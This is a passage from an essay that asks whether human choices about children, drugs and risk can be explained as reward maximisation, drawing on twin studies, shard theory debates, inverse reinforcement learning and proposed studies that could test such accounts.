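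Having a child may change what a person wants, which raises a separate problem for reward maximisation. Suppose a woman gets a reward of 10 a year from her work and friends. A child would take up time and cut this to 5. Given what she cares about now, the child's company would add only 2, for a total of 7. But once she became a mother, her brain would respond differently and the child's company would add 9, for a total of 14. A reward maximiser who knew this would have the child, since 14 is more than 10. A woman who acts on her present desires might believe all this and still decide against having a child, because she wants to go on caring about her work as much as she does now.

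Many childless people have heard from people with children that they would love being a parent. Someone who doubts this can choose not to have children and still be maximising expected reward, so better evidence against the theory that humans maximise reward comes from people who believe it, have considered the risk that things go badly, and still choose not to have children. A fall in birth rates can't show how many such people there are.

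Paul suggests that people could choose parenthood to discover what it is like and who they will become, without trying to predict whether they will enjoy it. A reward theorist might say that discovery is itself rewarding. Either way, curiosity explains having a first child much better than having an eighth, because parents of seven already know what having a child is like.

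## Why people differ, and whether a reward account could be shown wrong

The parents of eight children and a couple with none may have been born with different reward functions, or they may have learned different things from similar ones. A reward theorist could use either explanation for the two families, and for drug users and climbers too. This makes the theory hard to prove wrong, because the theorist can always choose whichever explanation fits.

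### Differences within a culture and between cultures

When people who grew up in the same culture differ in how much they want something, Byrnes usually takes this as evidence that their innate drives differ in strength. Nearly everybody would learn a habit that was a good idea for nearly everybody, so when only some people have a habit, they probably differ from the others in what rewards them. He usually takes differences between whole cultures as evidence of learning.

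A reader of Byrnes's work on status objected that he was treating both universal and variable behaviour as evidence for genes. Byrnes answered that a drive can exist in everyone and still vary in strength. He said that some people strongly want to eat as soon as they are slightly short of food, whereas his own children hardly seem to want food when they are hungry and just get crankier.

By this rule, Honnold and a climber who always uses a rope probably differ in their innate drives, while the Amish have probably learned to want larger families than their neighbours do. But the rule works less well for unusual activities. In *Heritability*, Byrnes points out that nearly every adult has tried being dishonest or vain, but hardly anyone has tried living in Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana. Someone who grew up there is far more likely to live there as an adult, because they know the place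 and think of it as an option. Few people have tried free soloing either, so the rule is less reliable for explaining why Honnold differs from other climbers.

Birth order provides some evidence that exposure matters. In a survey of one online community's readers, 72% of those with exactly one sibling were the older child. Siblings inherit genes at random from the same parents, whatever their birth order, so inherited drives can't explain the excess of older children. Byrnes suggests that younger siblings copy the older one's more ordinary interests, which leaves them less time to discover niche ones. If he is right, people in the same culture can differ for reasons other than the strength of their drives.

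People in different cultures may also behave differently while finding the same things rewarding. Rigoli (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, separates knowledge of what an action leads to from the reward function, which scores the outcome. Someone may know that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar nine times out of ten, whether or not they like chocolate. A woman who grew up among large families may expect older children to help look after younger ones. That belief could lead her to have eight children even if she has the same reward function as a woman who has none.

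### What twin studies measure

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that is due to genetic differences. It runs from 0 to 1. The heritability of native language across the world is 0, because people would still speak just as many languages if they all had the same genes.

The simplest way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary. The usual model divides the variation into A (genes), C (the home that siblings share) and E (everything else, including luck and measurement error). The correlations between twins are then

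r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

so A is twice the difference between the two correlations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that identical twins correlate at 0.5 in their willingness to take risks, and fraternal twins at 0.25. Then A is 0.5, C is 0 and E is 0.5. According to Byrnes, studies of most adult traits in rich countries find roughly this pattern. He adds that, to judge an adopted child's risk of alcoholism, we should ask about the biological parents' drinking and not the adoptive parents'.

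Predictions from DNA are much weaker. A polygenic score adds up the tiny effects of many DNA variants. According to figures Byrnes quotes from the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, these scores account for about 40% of the variation in height, 15% in education, and less than 5% in personality or depression. Part of the figure for education reflects the families people come from. An earlier education score accounted for 11% of the variation between unrelated people but only 3–4% between siblings.

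Byrnes thinks genes that act in combination explain much of the gap for personality and behaviour. Suppose people get badly injured in sport mainly when they both seek thrills and have weak bones. If 1,000 variants affect each trait, there are a million relevant pairs of variants, each with an effect far too small to detect. Identical twins share all of these pairs, while fraternal twins share only about a quarter. So if a trait depended entirely on such pairs, and identical twins correlated at 0.4, fraternal twins would correlate at 0.1. The formulas would then give an A of 0.6 and a C of −0.2, which is impossible because a share of the variation can't be negative. Byrnes finds this pattern in a study of divorce. If addiction and risk-taking are similar, genes could matter a great deal even if DNA scores remained poor at predicting who will use heroin or climb without a rope.

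### The dispute over shard theory

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller uses behaviour genetics to argue against shard theory, the view that past reward forms people's desires. He thinks it comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate that starts with a few innate rewards and learns everything else. He cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 bodily and behavioural traits, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and the home that twins shared usually made a negligible difference. He also reports that addictions to alcohol, nicotine, cannabis, cocaine and opiates are all heritable.

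Miller later challenged shard theorists to explain why some people become addicted to fentanyl, some stay childless for their careers while others have six children, and some climb without ropes.

In the comments on *The heritability of human values*, Pope replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values, and that it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism but doesn't predict any particular level of heritability. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability. It is heritable, but evolution probably didn't build a circuit for it, because our distant ancestors had little use for it. Genes might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn. Another commenter suggested that playing basketball is heritable mostly because height is.

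Miller also argued that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth, heritability should fall as people grow up and learn, but the heritability of general intelligence rises. Byrnes wasn't surprised by this, because adults have come across more ideas than children have. A girl whose reward function would make authoritarian politics appealing, for example, can't become an authoritarian until she comes across the idea. By the same reasoning, genes that make opioids unusually rewarding can't have that effect on someone who has never taken one.

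Twin studies also can't explain differences between cultures or generations, because researchers usually run them within a single culture. If every woman in a country had one child fewer than she would have had fifty years earlier, the average would fall, but the differences between women would stay the same, and so would the heritability of family size.

So the twin studies count against the idea that childhood rewards fix people's desires for life, though they don't refute shard theory. If childhood rewards did fix desires, people who grew up in the same home should resemble each other as adults more than they do, because the same parents controlled many of their rewards. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes replies that parents control less than we might think. They may praise a child a few times a day, while the child may find defiant thoughts rewarding thousands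 of times a day. But he also thinks people go on learning as adults until their habits suit their own reward functions, and he points to how quickly Americans changed their minds about gay marriage.

Identical twins typically correlate at only about 0.5, even when they have grown up in the same home. They should be more similar than that if people with the same reward function always came to want the same things. Some of the difference is measurement error, and some is luck in the opportunities they get. Nobody knows how large the rest is, but it suggests that desires also depend on accidents of experience, as Turner's account implies.

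### Why a heritable difference need not be a difference in reward

Genes can affect behaviour in ways that have nothing to do with reward. Byrnes repeats the sociologist Christopher Jencks's example of a society that despises red-haired children, where their families and schools neglect them. The children would do badly on intelligence tests, so the genes for red hair would look like genes for low intelligence. A commenter on Byrnes's work notes that someone born small and weak has more to fear from aggressive people, and may learn to be more anxious for that reason alone.

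Genes can lead to drug use in several ways, as the five imaginary people who faced the same drug show. Ana refused it, and the other four took it. Genes might make Ben impatient, make Cara optimistic about the risk, make the drug more rewarding for Dev, or make it harder for Ed to keep a job. In each case, a twin study would find that drug use was heritable, but only Dev's reward function differs from Ana's.

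Moore and Shenk (2016) also stress that heritability describes variation between people in a population, not what causes a trait in any one of them. A heritability of 0.5 for addiction therefore doesn't mean that half of a particular man's addiction comes from his genes. The figure can change even when nobody's genes or rewards do. If dealers contaminated half the cocaine supply with fentanyl at random, overdose deaths would become less heritable, because more of them would be due to chance.

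To show that inherited differences in reward explain drug use, researchers would have to measure how rewarding each person finds the drug. They could then check whether twins have similar drug habits mainly because they find the drug similarly rewarding.

### Why choices do not reveal rewards

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In one of the first papers on it, Ng and Russell (2000) recognised that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best.

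Other cases matter more. Suppose a drug brings a reward now but reduces reward by 2 in every later period, and Ana, Gil and Hana all refuse it. The table gives their scores for taking the drug under this offer and two others. The second offer adds a payment with a reward of 2. The third has no payment, but this reduction lasts for only one period.

| Person | Reward from the drug | γ | Ordinary offer | With the payment | Cost lasts one period |
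|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0.9 | −8 | −6 | +8.2 |
| Gil | 7 | 0.8 | −1 | +1 | +5.4 |
| Hana | 0 | 0.8 | −8 | −6 | −1.6 |

We learn almost nothing from their first refusal about how rewarding they find the drug. When we add the payment, Gil accepts but the other two still refuse. When we shorten the harm so that the drug does little damage, Ana accepts but Hana still refuses. With enough different offers, we could work out both numbers for each person, provided that all three always pick the option with the highest score.

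Without that assumption, we face the problem in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* again, since many pairs of planner and reward function fit the same behaviour. Suppose we know Hana's policy for every possible situation. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who wrote the paper, show that all of these pairs fit her policy perfectly:

- The planner ignores reward and always produces Hana's policy, and every reward is 0.
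- The planner picks the act with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever Hana does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner picks the act with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever Hana does and 0 for anything else.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity gives us no reason to reject these pairs in favour of a sensible explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The odd pairs need little more than a description of Hana's policy. A sensible explanation, in which she values her health but is weak-willed at parties, also has to contain enough information to produce that policy, so it can't be much shorter, and they argue that it will usually be longer. They assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

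The mistake could lead anyone trying to help Hana to serve her badly. Whatever they do on her behalf, their loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

This proof covers inferences from behaviour alone. If reward is a physical signal in the brain, researchers could in principle measure it directly, although dopamine isn't yet a reliable measure. Until they can, a reward theorist has to assume something about how people plan and then check whether the assumption holds in other settings.

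### Predicting choices in a new setting

Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred reward functions from how 23 university students played a gambling game. The students pumped up 30 balloons on a screen, earning 10 points per pump, but lost a balloon's points if it burst. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 128th.

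The best strategy was to stop after 64 pumps, but the students made only about 29 per balloon. The 30th pump had a 1 in 99 chance of losing 290 points and a 98 in 99 chance of gaining 10, so it added about 7 points on average.

The researchers assumed the students chose almost optimally for some other reward function. They built this function from 11 features, such as the number of pumps so far and whether the previous balloon had burst at the same point. The number of pumps so far had more weight for students who took more risks, while earlier bursts had more weight for cautious students.

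But a student who stops early because the last balloon burst may simply expect the next one to burst too, and the method counts that belief about risk as part of the reward function. The students also didn't know the odds, so they may have stopped early out of ignorance. The researchers tested the fitted functions only on held-back choices from the same game, and left comparisons with rival models to future work.

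A harder test would use a reward function fitted to the balloon game to predict behaviour elsewhere. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which scores on the game correlated with self-reported drinking, drug use and gambling. This suggests that willingness to take risks carries over to some extent. But Honnold takes extreme risks on cliffs and avoids alcohol and drugs, so a single number for willingness to take risks would predict his behaviour badly.

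Low agreement between two tests doesn't prove that they measure different things, because both may be noisy. Byrnes mentions a set of mental tests on which people's scores correlated at only 0.55 with their own scores four weeks later. If two tests measure exactly the same trait, and their errors are unrelated, the correlation we should expect between them is

√(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are each test's correlation with itself on another day. If these are 0.55 and 0.3, the two tests will correlate at only about 0.41. A reward theorist can fairly use this defence, but only after measuring how noisy the tests are.

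### What a reward account has to forbid

A reward account can be shown wrong only if it rules out choices that people could easily make. Suppose researchers have measured Ana's reward from the drug as 10 and her discount factor as 0.9. The account then predicts that she will refuse the ordinary offer and accept the one whose cost lasts a single period. If she refuses both, the account is wrong about her, unless new evidence supports a different reward or discount factor.

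People make mistakes, so the account has to allow some exceptions. A common model makes the probability of each choice proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Taking the drug when the penalty lasts one period scores 8.2 for Ana, and refusing scores 0, so she should refuse only about once in 3,600 offers. If she refused every week, the model would be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann note that real mistakes tend to be systematic, as when someone repeatedly gives in to a temptation, and a model of random mistakes handles these badly.

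A reward account also has to explain more facts than it has adjustable numbers, as Baudin and colleagues' model of family size does. If a theorist gives each person their own reward and discount factor but explains only one choice per person, the account has two adjustable numbers for every fact.

Defenders also need to decide which quantity they think guides a choice. Byrnes gives the example of Carol, who is deciding whether to take cocaine. He thinks her choice depends on whether the thought of taking it appeals to her at that moment, not on whether cocaine would bring her more reward over time or whether she expects it to. If Carol takes the drug and ruins her life, a defender could say that the thought appealed to her. If she refuses although the thought appeals to her, the defender could say that she expected to suffer later. A defender who uses both explanations can explain either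 choice, so neither choice could show the account wrong.

The claim that people aim at reward itself needs the same care. One commenter on Miller's essay argues that millions of people must know about electrodes that stimulate the brain's reward centres, and that many of them could afford full-time carers while they used one, yet the commenter has never heard of anybody doing this for fun. The surgery is dangerous and few surgeons would agree to perform it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence against the claim. A defender could reply that people want the stimulation only after they have felt it, but should then also predict that most people who had tried it would give up a great deal to have it again.

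### Studies that could count against a reward account

Surgeons give opioids to many patients who have never taken them before. Researchers could measure how much each patient likes the drug, how hard they will work for another dose, how willing they are to wait for a larger sum of money, and what they would lose if they became addicted. They would measure effort as well as liking because people can work for a dose of morphine that they don't notice. Before following the patients up, the researchers would write down their predictions of who would be taking opioids a year later. If these were no better than predictions based on age, sex and past drug use, differences in reward and patience would not explain much.

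In the laboratory, researchers could have the same people play the balloon game, choose between smaller and larger sums of money, and work for snacks on several days. They would fit each person's reward function and discount factor to two of these tasks and use them to predict choices in the third. They would also make predictions from the same data using models based on habit and on goals. If, after allowing for noise, the reward account predicted choices no better than assuming that everyone behaves like the average person, that would be evidence against it.

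Family size would need a longer study. Researchers could follow women who grew up in one city but whose parents came from countries with very different birth rates. These women would face similar wages, rents and childcare costs. If people have similar innate drives and respond mainly to prices, women with similar incomes should have similar numbers of children, wherever their parents came from. If the daughters of parents from high-fertility countries had more children, a defender of the reward account might say that they were seeking their parents' approval. To test this, the researchers would have to ask the women at 18 whose opinion mattered most to them and how many children those people thought a woman should have. If approval is the reward that matters, women who cared mainly about their local friends' opinions should have about as many children as those friends thought right. If they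 had large families anyway, approval would not explain it. Including women from the same countries who were adopted as babies by local families would help show whether the difference came from genes or upbringing.
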